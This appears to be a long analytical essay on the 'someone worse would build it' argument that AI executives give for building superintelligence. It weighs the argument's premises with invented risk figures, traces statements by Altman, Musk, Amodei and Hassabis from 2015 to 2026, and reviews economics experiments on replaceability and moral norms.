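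The beans argument is a good answer to an engineer or a small company that says its contribution to a dangerous race is negligible. It does not answer someone who really would be replaced, because the total harm would then be the same without them. In such cases a consequentialist has to look for side effects, such as the example that taking part sets for others. Glover also considered a principle, which he named after the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that people should refuse to let evil into the world through their own acts, even if it will come in anyway.

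### A shared norm or a private weighing

A utilitarian in George's position could take the job without thinking about any norm. He would choose the future with less weapons research, and he would reason the same way if everyone around him approved of chemical weapons. An executive might likewise think that building superintelligence is bad only because it is dangerous, and see the company's work as the less dangerous of two paths. This executive would be granting that building it is bad, but not that a shared rule forbids it.

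The speaker's description of the rival is one clue to whether they are applying a norm. A speaker who says the rival's engineers are less skilled is predicting more accidents, while one who calls the rival reckless or irresponsible is applying a standard they think it ought to meet. That standard may not rule out building superintelligence, since a person can think that anyone may build it if they are careful.

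Another clue is what the speaker thinks the company still owes. People who break a promise for a good reason usually think they should explain themselves, make amends, and keep the promise later if they can. An executive who offered outsiders a say in the company's decisions because the company was endangering them would be acting like someone who had overridden a rule. If the executive were only choosing the smaller risk, they would have nothing to make up for as long as the risk estimates were right.

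People may want to justify themselves even when nobody else disapproves. In *The Mark of Responsibility*, the legal philosopher John Gardner argues that rational beings cannot help wanting their "wrongs and mistakes" to have been justified or, failing that, excused. An excuse is second best because the person offering it admits to having lacked good enough reasons. If Gardner is right, executives would look for a justification even if they feared only that they were making a mistake, and even if nobody else asked for one.

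### The premises

The "someone worse" argument needs four premises:

1. Someone will build superintelligence whether or not this company does.
2. The builder who would take the company's place is worse.
3. The company's joining neither hastens superintelligence nor raises everyone's risk, or at least not by enough to cancel the benefit.
4. The company has no better option, such as working for a joint halt.

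Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objections to racing are relevant to all four. They write mainly about states and national self-interest, but they hold that the objections also undermine the moral case for racing. The objections apply less neatly to companies, which cannot sign treaties or impose sanctions and probably influence foreign governments less than a national programme would.

**It will be built anyway.** Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race regardless. They think nobody is ever in that situation, because deciding to race makes rivals more likely to race too. Rivals may conclude that they must race to avoid domination, or that mutual restraint is hopeless, and the prediction then becomes self-fulfilling. Whether China is racing at all is disputed. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum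 and Dung (2026) still judged in October 2026 that it did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The premise can also be circular among companies. If five companies each build only because the other four will, each is right about the others, but all five could stop.

**The substitute is worse.** When a company calls itself careful, it usually means that it works harder on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their designers intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, and alignment directly removes only one of them, a takeover by misaligned AI. People could still use an obedient system to seize power, a frightened government could start a war to stop a rival from getting one, rapid disruptions could add up to social collapse, and humans could gradually hand over control to AI under competitive pressure. A careful company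 may be better placed to handle some of these other risks too, but it would have to show this separately.

The company must also keep the worse builder from building later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first developer could count on a lasting lead, since rivals can steal its models, train their own systems on its outputs or sabotage its data centres. If the rival builds its own dangerous system a year later, the careful company's system has not replaced the rival's. A company that intended to use its lead to stop all later builders would avoid this problem, but it would have to justify its claim to enormous power.

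**The argument assumes that joining does no harm of its own.** If a race doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them, so they make less progress on safety by the time any given level arrives. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety research, and makes it harder to stop when a test reveals a danger. Rendall and colleagues add the risks of losing to a rival and of setting off a war, which earlier arms races also carried.

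Companies can reasonably reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and may soon rely on AI to do much of the research, so slowing frontier development could also slow safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly accept this, but point out that legislation, public debate and treaties also reduce the risk and cannot move much faster just because AI does.

**There is no better option.** Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour international cooperation, from shared safety tests to an agreement not to build AGI. Inspectors could help verify an agreement by monitoring the large computing clusters that frontier training still seems likely to need, and sanctions could discourage cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage each other's most advanced projects, because a mistake could escalate to nuclear war.

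*If Anyone Builds It* argues that people who sincerely thought it horrible either to build superintelligence themselves or to let China build it "would at least raise the topic" of an international treaty. This was a good objection to many people in the industry in 2025, but it is weaker against executives who have since called for a slowdown. They may say they need to run a leading company to have any influence over a joint halt. That is plausible, but the influence is worth having only if they use it, and each advance they make to keep it may make a halt harder to agree on.

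### A break-even example

Some invented figures show how the premises combine. Suppose that if a careful company abstains, a worse builder has a 90% chance of succeeding, and that the worse builder's system carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe if the company abstains is then 0.9 × 20%, or 18%.

If the careful company joins, someone certainly builds superintelligence. The careful company wins half the time, with a 10% risk, and the rival wins the other half, with a 20% risk. The average is 15%, plus whatever joining adds to both risks, for example because both sides cut their testing short. Joining is worse than staying out if it adds more than 3 points to each risk. If it adds 2 points, the overall risk is 17% and the company has made the world slightly safer, but if it adds 4, the risk is 19% and the company should have stayed out.

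Small changes to the assumptions can remove this margin altogether.

| Assumption | Risk if the company abstains | Risk if it joins, before any addition | Largest addition it can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 18% | 15% | 3 points |
| The rival is certain to succeed | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| The rival succeeds with probability 0.75 | 15% | 15% | None |
| The careful company wins only one time in five | 18% | 18% | None |
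| The careful company's own risk is 16% | 18% | 18% | None |

The argument also gets weaker each time someone acts on it. Suppose a second careful company, also with a 10% risk, considers entering, and each of the three companies would then have an equal chance of winning. Before counting the risk that entries add, the average falls from 15% to about 13.3%, so the second company's entry lowers the overall risk only if it adds less than about 1.7 points. If every entry adds 2 points, the first careful company reduces the overall risk from 18% to 17%, but the second raises it to about 17.3%, so the second could sincerely make the same argument as the first and be wrong.

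The calculation also assumes that only one company ever builds. If the rival still built its own system after the careful company succeeded, humanity would have to survive both. The chance of surviving a 10% risk and then a 20% risk is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, which leaves a 28% risk of catastrophe, well above the 18% from abstaining.

These figures leave out the benefits of superintelligence, which might persuade some people to join at a slightly higher risk. They also leave out the objection that nobody may expose others to a 15% risk of catastrophe without their consent, even to spare them an 18% risk. Someone who shares Williams's doubts could accept the arithmetic and still refuse to join.

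### Why soundness matters

If its premises are true, the "someone worse" argument is a good reason to build superintelligence, and an executive who gives it may be reporting what persuaded them. They could give it even in a world with no norm against building superintelligence, if they and their listeners wanted to avoid a catastrophe. Their use of the argument would therefore be weak evidence that such a norm exists.

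A weak argument is more revealing when someone holds it firmly. If an executive keeps repeating the argument after critics have shown that a premise is false, its merits no longer explain why the executive uses it. One explanation is that listeners would disapprove of the company's work without a justification. But people also hold on to weak arguments because they are optimistic or stand to make a great deal of money. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that the people who started AI companies were those who had found a way to convince themselves that everything would be fine.

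It is also hard to establish that the argument is weak. In the example, it works if the rival's probability of success is 0.9 and fails if it is 0.75, and nobody can estimate such a probability that precisely. Well-informed people can therefore disagree about the conclusion without any of them using the argument as an excuse. Experimenters can avoid this difficulty by deciding in advance whether a replacement exists and then observing who appeals to one even when none exists.

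How executives treat the argument's premises is better evidence of whether they rely on it than how confident they sound. An executive who relies on it has a reason to find out how far ahead the rival is and whether their own company has sped the rival up. They would reconsider if the rival cancelled its project. An executive who instead named a new rival the next day might be right about that one too, but after several such substitutions it would be reasonable to suspect that the company's decision to build had never depended on a worse rival.

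## What AI executives have said, and to whom

In May 2015, about six months before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman told Elon Musk in an email that humanity almost certainly could not stop AI and that it would be good if Google did not build it first. By August 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were giving related reasons for building AI on conference stages, in essays and on their companies' websites. The executives' arguments varied, and some of them made different arguments to different audiences.

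| Date | Speaker | Audience | Form of argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Altman | Musk, privately | Replacement argument, with Google as the builder to avoid |
| February 2016 | Musk | OpenAI's founders, privately | "Someone worse" argument |
| March 2025 | Amodei | Foreign-policy specialists | Race argument |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | Business leaders at Davos | Conditional restraint |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Davos, and readers of his essay | Replacement argument about companies, race argument about countries |
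| April 2026 | Musk | A jury | "Someone worse" argument |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Policymakers, researchers and rival companies | Conditional restraint, with a "someone worse" argument against slowing alone |
| July 2026 | Hassabis | American policymakers | Conditional restraint |

The table doesn't show how often executives say such things, because reporters quote the striking remarks. An hour-long interview about products in which nobody mentions extinction would never appear in it. A proper count would cover all of an executive's public appearances and record how often the subject came up, who raised it and what the executive answered. The private emails are an even more selective sample. They are public because Musk sued OpenAI and OpenAI released some itself during the dispute, so both sides had reasons to pick the ones that helped them.

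### The emails of 2015 and 2016

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of court documents and OpenAI's own releases, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* agree on this passage. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then led. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would earn start-up-like pay if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

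Altman did not explain what was wrong with Google, and he did not claim that its engineers would be careless. His plan for a nonprofit and an email he sent a month later suggest that he objected because Google would own the result. In the email, he proposed using AI for "individual empowerment" and said this distributed future "seems the safest".

Musk was blunter in February 2016. When Greg Brockman, who was recruiting for OpenAI, asked him how far to go in matching rivals' salaries, Musk answered that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* adds that, according to Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, Musk was worried that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Musk used the "someone worse" argument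 to justify spending whatever it took to hire the best people. OpenAI had already raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000 the day after its launch, when Altman expected DeepMind to make large counteroffers. Side effects like this competition for staff tend to be left out of the "someone worse" argument.

These emails are harder to explain as public relations than anything the same people said later. In May 2015 OpenAI did not yet exist, so Altman had no products to advertise, no regulator to placate and no company to defend. But according to Fortune (2026), he and Musk spent weeks discussing their fears about AI before they founded OpenAI, so Altman was pitching a project to a rich man who already worried about AI. He could have written the same three sentences out of sincere concern or to win Musk's support.

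Even if the email was sincere, it is weak evidence of a norm. Altman probably saw a danger, since he would hardly have considered whether anyone could stop AI unless stopping had some appeal. But he seems to have been weighing two futures privately, and he did not write as though other people would condemn him for building it. He presented the point about Google as an attraction of the project. The Center for AI Safety's warning came eight years later, and the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition ten years later.

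OpenAI's founders then left this reasoning out of the announcement they were drafting. In December 2015 Musk and Altman exchanged two versions of its opening paragraphs. Both promised to benefit humanity and to keep AI from being concentrated in a few hands, but neither version named Google or claimed that AI was coming anyway. Musk saw "a lot of value to having the public root for us to succeed", and told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract talent. If the argument had been a public relations device, the founders would probably have put it in the announcement.

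The emails do reveal a reason that the founders kept private for another decision, OpenAI's policy of sharing its research. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that the policy might increase the danger. Sutskever told his colleagues that it would be fine to stop sharing later, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", and Musk agreed. Two months later, when *Wired* asked about the policy, Brockman drafted an answer that admitted it might change but explained it only by what would most benefit the world. The emails show no comparable gap between private and public reasons on Google, though the founders seem to have feared Google and DeepMind more than they let on in the announcement.

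### From one worse builder to the next

Anthropic's founders set out to be better than OpenAI, as OpenAI's founders had set out to be better than Google. The company's public explanation, in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), was that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, "but we aren't confident it will go well". Two years later, in an interview before an audience of foreign-policy specialists, Dario Amodei said he left OpenAI at the end of 2020 because he and his colleagues "didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

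By the time of that interview, in March 2025, Amodei was also worried about China. He thought DeepSeek had recently become the first Chinese company able to match the engineering of the leading American laboratories. He supported talks with Beijing but was not optimistic. With so much economic and military value at stake for China, he found it "hard to imagine them slowing down significantly". He thought that democracies could pass laws to restrain their own companies, and that strong evidence of AI acting against human interests might make China more cooperative. He also told the audience that whoever dominated AI would have "military and economic dominance everywhere", and called for tighter controls on chip exports.

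Amodei can partly defend the move from one worse rival to the next, which may look suspicious, because DeepSeek's progress was real and many people outside Anthropic noticed it. The ranking of builders is more doubtful. Musk feared in 2016 that Hassabis would become a dictator. In January 2026 Amodei shared a stage with Hassabis at Davos, the annual meeting of business and political leaders, and said that if America stopped selling chips to China, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis", which he was "very confident" they could work out. Musk and Amodei may both have been sincere, but they can't both have been right about Hassabis unless he or his position changed a great deal in those ten years.

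The Davos exchange, which the World Economic Forum published as a machine-generated transcript, is also a rare case of an executive raising the objection himself. Hassabis had said that a slightly slower pace might be good but would need coordination. Amodei expected AI to surpass people sooner than Hassabis did, but said he preferred Hassabis's slower timeline. He then asked why the industry could not slow down to match it. The chair, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told him he could just slow down. Amodei replied that "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace", and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He evidently expected listeners to think that a company that wanted more time ought to take it.

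In another interview that week, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other major AI company in the world were willing, and he answered "I think so". He described an old hope that scientists would take the last steps to AGI together, in an international laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. But he added that if one company, one country or even the whole West paused, "it's no use unless the whole world agrees". New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes the writer Robert Wright, who thought this a "pretty easy thing to say" because nobody expected the other companies to agree soon. Wright is right that Hassabis gave up nothing by saying it in January 2026, but Hassabis still made a concession that goes beyond the race argument.

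In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published the same month, Amodei ruled out even a joint halt by the democracies. He called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". If one company did not build it, "others will do so nearly as fast", and if every company in the democratic countries held back, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He wrote "nearly", so even on his account abstaining would gain a little time. His claim about companies is only the replacement argument, because he did not write there that the other companies were worse, a charge he made only against the autocracies. He proposed denying the autocracies chips for a few years so that the democracies could use part of their lead to build more carefully.

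Elsewhere in the essay he ranked AI companies as the next risk after authoritarian governments, and called this "somewhat awkward to say" as the head of one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted the remark. Executives in most industries do not describe companies like their own as a danger to civilisation. It is hard to know whether he found the remark awkward because of a norm against what his company does, since people also feel awkward when they merely seem inconsistent.

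### Musk before the jury

Musk explained under oath in April 2026 why he entered the field, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying its founding mission as a nonprofit. He told the jury that AI "could kill us all", Fortune reported, and traced OpenAI's origin to an argument in which Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist". He had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which then had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). This account matches his 2016 emails, which makes it more credible than most litigants' testimony about their own motives.

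It does not explain why Musk later founded xAI. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers that Musk, despite the risks he described, "is creating a company that is in the exact same space". She was pointing out an inconsistency and did not suggest that nobody should build AI. Musk's stated reason in 2025 was that he would rather take part than watch. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the advisory jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims.

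### Offers to slow down together

Anthropic changed its emphasis on 4 June 2026, when it published *When AI builds itself*. The paper described how far Anthropic's models had taken over the work of building their successors, and argued that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Anthropic wrote that if there were systems to verify a halt, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

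A coordinated pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms, and each would need to be able to check on the others. Someone would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. Anthropic thought AI would be harder to control than missiles, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. It cited the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces as proof that verification can work, but noted that such arrangements took decades to build. One laboratory could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic argued that this "accomplishes much less" because it would only change who was in front. If a slowdown let "the least cautious actors" catch up, it could leave everyone less safe.

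Amodei's January essay and Anthropic's June post agree that stopping alone is of little use, but they differ over whether anyone could organise a joint stop. Amodei argued that the autocracies could not be persuaded, partly because there was no means of enforcement. Anthropic treated the same gap as a problem to work on, and promised research and meetings to help solve it. This answers part of Wright's objection to Hassabis, since a company that helps build a verification system makes it more likely that others will one day hold it to its offer.

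Anthropic wrote in the post that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because a laboratory that continued while the others paused could take the lead. Those are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so insisting on verification makes sense. But an executive who never meant to stop could also insist on it, and would probably set the standard of proof too high for anyone to meet. Anthropic had not said how much verification would be enough.

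Hassabis came closest to admitting a fault. At Stanford in June he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). The following month he wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that people could solve the technical risks only if they gave themselves enough time, and that "as a field and as a wider society, we aren't doing that". His reason was that "we are locked in" an intense commercial and geopolitical race. This is closer to an excuse than a justification, because he conceded that his field fell short of a standard and blamed the circumstances. But the standard concerns how fast and how carefully people do the work. He expected AGI to bring "a new golden age of scientific discovery", and nothing in the essay suggests that he thought it wrong to build.

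He proposed an American standards body, overseen by the government and funded mostly by the industry, that would test frontier models before release. If the danger became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. By the end of the summer, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build a mechanism for slowing development if necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Amodei and Altman publicly backed a slowdown soon after, in September.

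In all these offers, the executives accepted, with varying firmness, that the leading companies should slow down together if the technology advanced beyond anyone's ability to control it. None accepted a duty to stop alone or proposed never building superintelligence.

### Executives who saw little danger

If only executives who believe in the danger justify building AI, that belief may explain the justifications without a norm. Mark Zuckerberg is a useful comparison because Facebook (now Meta) was already competing for the same researchers in 2016. He thought Musk's fears were "hysterical". In an email in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, a *New York Times* reporter quotes him as saying that machines would remain subservient "unless we really mess something up", and that disease and violence were more likely causes of disaster. He praised AI's benefits, including a system that could diagnose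 skin cancer on a phone, and did not mention a worse builder in these remarks. Musk told the same reporter that AI was a double-edged sword and that he and his colleagues had created OpenAI so that no single company or person would control AI.

Musk and Zuckerberg faced the same public, in the same industry and in the same month, and only Musk, who feared AI, explained why he was building it. We would expect this if belief in danger produces the justification. But a norm could produce the same pattern, because someone who denies the danger has no need to argue that someone worse would build it, whatever norms he accepts. If both men had accepted a rule against building AI that people cannot control, Musk would have needed an exception to it, while Zuckerberg would have needed only to say that machines would stay under control, which is roughly what he did say.

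Two other kinds of executive would be more informative. One who saw no danger, but told the public that a worse company would otherwise build superintelligence, would most likely be worried about public disapproval. One who believed that AI might kill everyone, and built it without offering any reason, would suggest by doing so that they felt no norm against it. Musk's remark about preferring to take part comes close to this second case, though he also said that he had first held back for a while.

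By 2026 support for outside tests had spread well beyond the laboratories that talk most about extinction. In *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, Peers listed Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella among those who praised Hassabis's plan, along with Altman, Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block and several investors. Nadella's praise is little evidence of how he would justify building superintelligence, because a software company has good commercial reasons to want tests for cybersecurity flaws even if its chief executive gives no thought to extinction.

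### Lobbying and sacrifices

If executives mean what they say about worse rivals, their lobbying should reflect it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures, and had lobbied for controls on chip exports. He had been ambivalent about SB 1047, California's more ambitious 2024 attempt to address catastrophic risks, because he thought rules written too early might miss the real dangers. He now wanted mandatory independent tests for the most powerful models, and for the government to have the power to block the release of any that failed.

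That power would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, and a company that just wanted to look responsible could have proposed only disclosure. But nothing on Amodei's list would stop anyone from training a dangerous model. He accepted that stricter measures might soon be necessary but wrote, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". His company had called for an option to pause only days or weeks earlier. Hassabis's standards body goes further in this respect because it could coordinate a slowdown in development.

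Export controls are much weaker evidence of a norm, because they restrain only the foreign rival and help American companies stay ahead. They do follow from Amodei's beliefs about autocracies, as does Anthropic's reported work with the National Security Agency. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the press reported in June 2026 that the company had placed half a dozen engineers with the agency to work on offensive cyber operations. This would be hard to defend on the dangers of AI alone, but it is consistent with a fear of Chinese dominance. It suggests that the race argument guides Anthropic's actions as well as its statements.

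Critics suspect the companies are lobbying for a simpler reason, to gain an advantage over competitors. In July 2026 Altman proposed an American-led international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify companies and countries. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers and technical staff to get certified, while start-ups would struggle. It also reported fears of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to make an industry safer end up protecting its largest firms. Hassabis's plan avoids some of this problem by exempting models below the frontier, but the regulator would still get most of its money from the largest companies.

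The 2015 emails do little to settle the suspicion. In May, Altman promised Musk that their project would "aggressively support all regulation", before they had any market position to protect. A month later he advised waiting to publish a letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way, so that he could present it as the thoughts of someone now building AI. He may have expected people to take a builder more seriously, but the delay also meant that he would ask for rules only after he had begun competing to build AI.

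Anthropic's best evidence of a sacrifice is its delay of the first version of Claude. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company held Claude back for about six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to "kick off a race". He believed the delay had "real commercial consequences". If his account is right, Anthropic once followed the rule against racing at its own expense. OpenAI started the race anyway by releasing ChatGPT, which also gave Anthropic's leaders a vivid reason to believe that if they held back, someone else would go ahead.

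Anthropic's leaders seem to have become less willing to hold back. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. From Claude 3 Opus onwards, Anthropic released models that it described as advancing the frontier, and the post alleges that it never clearly acknowledged a change of policy. These recollections come from a critic and describe impressions rather than promises. Still, a careful company that wants to influence the field can follow closely behind the leader, whereas taking the lead sets the pace for everyone else.

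Altman's first argument, in 2015, proposed to improve on Google by giving the technology to a nonprofit. OpenAI has since become what KTVU calls a capitalistic venture, worth $852 billion. Its leaders may have good reasons for the change, including the cost of computing power, and Musk did not win his case over it. But the original reason for preferring OpenAI to Google is now much weaker, and OpenAI has continued to develop the technology.

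None of the companies has given up a leading position to slow the field down. In early September 2026 Fortune described two of them as competing to look the most attuned to safety while avoiding any slowdown large enough to lose them customers. This does not prove that their offers to slow down were insincere, because a company that sincerely made a conditional offer would also keep going until the condition was met.

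### The charge of hype

Many critics think the warnings are advertising. Anthropic published its June post days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of $965 billion. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recalled the old accusation of "doom marketing", that the company promotes its products by calling them dangerously good. Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026) also remarked on the timing. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) instead disputed the claim that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI. If that objection is right, the warning is mistaken, though it could still be sincere.

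The usual reply is that the founders were worried long before they had anything to sell. Hassabis said at Davos that he and his colleagues had thought about the risks since at least the start of DeepMind, fifteen years earlier. That is a recollection that suits him. Altman's email is better evidence because he wrote it at the time, for one reader, before OpenAI existed, so he probably didn't invent the concern to sell a product. But the email can't show why he or anyone else chose to stress the danger in a particular month ten years later, when a sincere belief had also become commercially useful.

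Amodei rejects the charge that the warnings are hype. Some people in the industry complain that AI needs "better marketing", by which they mean fewer warnings. He answered in June that the public worries because the risks are real. The complaint is also some evidence against the charge, since people who sell AI would not object to warnings that helped them sell it. Warnings might attract investors, though, while putting off voters and ordinary customers.

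Anthropic's offer to pause is strange in an advertisement, because future shareholders learn from it that the company might one day stop its most important work. They could ignore it only if they thought the conditions would never be met. Wright likewise thought Hassabis's offer was easy to make because its conditions would never be met.

The charge of hype therefore applies most strongly to the statements that look most like evidence of a norm. In 2026, Hassabis admitted that his field was falling short and Anthropic described the conditions under which it would pause, but both were addressing a public whose approval they needed. In 2015, when Altman had no public to please, he wrote as if there were no rule against building superintelligence.

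## Experiments on "if I don't do it, someone else will"

Economists study the replacement argument by putting some volunteers in a situation where another participant can act if they refuse, putting others in one where nobody else can, and comparing how the two groups behave. Nobody can do the same with an AI executive's decision, by rerunning it without rivals to see whether the company would still build. Economists call the argument the "replacement excuse" or "replacement logic". Most of these experiments record what people do, not what they say, so "using the excuse" usually means behaving more selfishly when someone else could do the same thing.

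The results seem to conflict, partly because the experiments test different things: whether people share a norm against the act, whether that norm restrains them when someone else could do it instead, and whether repeating the argument gradually weakens the norm.

### How being replaceable changes behaviour

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered 252 people, mostly university students, ten euros each to have healthy mice gassed. The participants first watched a video of mice dying this way. Of the 124 who each decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. The other 128 decided in groups of eight about eight mice, without seeing each other's choices. Everyone who agreed received the money, and all eight mice died if even one person agreed. In these groups, 58.6% took the money, and every group killed its mice.

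A person is pivotal when their choice changes the outcome. In a group of eight, refusing saves the mice only if the other seven refuse too. If each of the seven were as likely to refuse as the people who decided alone, the chance of all seven refusing would be 0.54 to the power of seven, or about 1.3%.

Falk and colleagues assume that most people compare the money with the harm they expect to prevent by refusing. Suppose someone deciding alone would want at least 40 euros to let eight mice die. In a group, that person should take ten euros once they think their chance of being pivotal is below 25%, since 25% of 40 is ten. Other people follow a rule against killing and refuse regardless of that chance. Of the participants who thought they had no chance of being pivotal, 17.9% still refused.

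The participants' own estimates fit this account. *Organizations, Diffused Pivotality and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk and Szech, 2013), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reported that 90.7% of those who took the money put their chance of being pivotal at 20% or less, compared with 39.6% of those who refused. People gave these estimates just after choosing, so some may have lowered them to excuse themselves.

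Falk and colleagues examined that possibility in a second experiment, in which 481 people could keep 10 euros or let 15 euros go to a charity for children with cancer. They also asked 87 uninvolved people to predict how the groups would behave, and their estimates were about the same as the participants'. Participants and observers both overestimated how often one person's refusal would matter, so the excuse that someone else would do it was true more often than the participants believed.

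The charity experiment produced the same pattern as the mouse experiment. Among people who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where a single selfish choice destroyed the whole donation of 120 euros, 58.3% did. The experimenters then told each group whether its donation had survived and gave all participants a surprise second choice. The share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups but barely changed among people deciding alone.

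In another version, the eight members of a group chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. About a third took the money when the donation was still intact, and about 95% did once someone had destroyed it. Most participants were evidently willing to give up ten euros for sick children as long as doing so might help.

Falk and colleagues did not ask participants whether they thought taking the money was acceptable. They relied on the widespread view that unjustified harm is wrong. Their results show that people behave worse when they are replaceable, but not whether these people had stopped believing in a norm or only stopped following it.

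### Whether a norm holds people back

Bartling and Özdemir's 2017 working paper, *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, compared situations with and without a norm against the selfish act. When no norm existed, participants were more inclined to act selfishly if another participant could do so instead. They did not use this excuse when a norm classified the act as immoral.

If this pattern holds generally, it counts against Finnemore and Sikkink's inference from justifications to norms. A company that builds superintelligence because someone else would build it anyway would be acting like the participants who had no norm to restrain them. Its reliance on the argument would suggest that the norm was weak or missing.

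Bartling and Özdemir made the claim more cautiously in their 2023 journal article of the same title, writing that their data were "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the excuse's effect on behaviour. This wording allows that a norm may only reduce the effect, and that something else may explain the pattern. An act that people condemn may differ in other ways from one that they tolerate, and the effect of an excuse is harder to detect when few people are tempted to use it.

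Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, found nearly the opposite. They set up markets in which five buyers and five sellers traded anonymously. Each trade earned money for the buyer and the seller but cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF, enough to buy measles vaccine for two people. The early trades were lucrative, while the last ones left the buyer and seller only 20 cents to share. They compared three types of market, with 100 participants each, that differed in how many trades one person could make.

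| | One trade each | Three trades each | No personal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can others make the trades that one person refuses? | No | No | Yes |
| Trades made, as a share of the maximum | 75.5% | 78.3% | 99% |
| Participants who tried to trade for the smallest gains | 16% | 32% | 83% |

With a personal limit, anyone who refused to trade reduced the number of donations that the market could destroy. Without one, other traders could make the trades that someone refused, and almost every possible trade went ahead. The last three trades in a market without personal limits destroyed €4.50 of donations so that the traders could share 60 cents. Ziegler and colleagues also had the same people decide alone, before and after the market, and on average only 9% of them would cancel a donation for 20 cents.

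After the trading, Ziegler and colleagues asked everyone how socially appropriate it was to cancel a €1.50 donation to earn one euro. Participants could earn two euros for giving the most common answer in their session, so they had a reason to report what they thought the others believed. This measures a norm better than asking for private opinions, because a norm has to be shared. On average, participants in every market rated the act as "somewhat socially inappropriate" or worse, and the ratings did not differ detectably between the markets. The question was about a gain of one euro, but people would hardly find it more acceptable to cancel the same donation for ten cents.

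People can stop complying with a norm without losing it, because they may still think the act is wrong. Most traders without a personal limit did this, and they could still describe the norm they had just broken. One wrote afterwards that the selfishness in the market had almost made them cry.

People who have lost a norm have no reason to want it enforced, but people who have only stopped complying with it may welcome a rule that binds everybody. Ziegler and colleagues therefore expect some support for measures that let one person's restraint affect the outcome again. They suggest taxes or personal limits on trade, but are wary of a market-wide quota because others can use up whatever share a conscientious trader leaves. By the same reasoning, a cap on each AI company's growth in capability, which OpenAI floated in 2023, would preserve the effect of one company's restraint better than a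 single cap for the whole industry.

### Why the norm restrained people in one case and not in the other

Without personal limits on trades, a few unscrupulous traders could in principle have done most of the damage. Ziegler and colleagues tested this by forming groups only from people with middling scruples, and these groups still made 99.8% of the possible trades. In the original groups, 72% of the more scrupulous half tried to make the least profitable trades, so a few unscrupulous people cannot account for the results.

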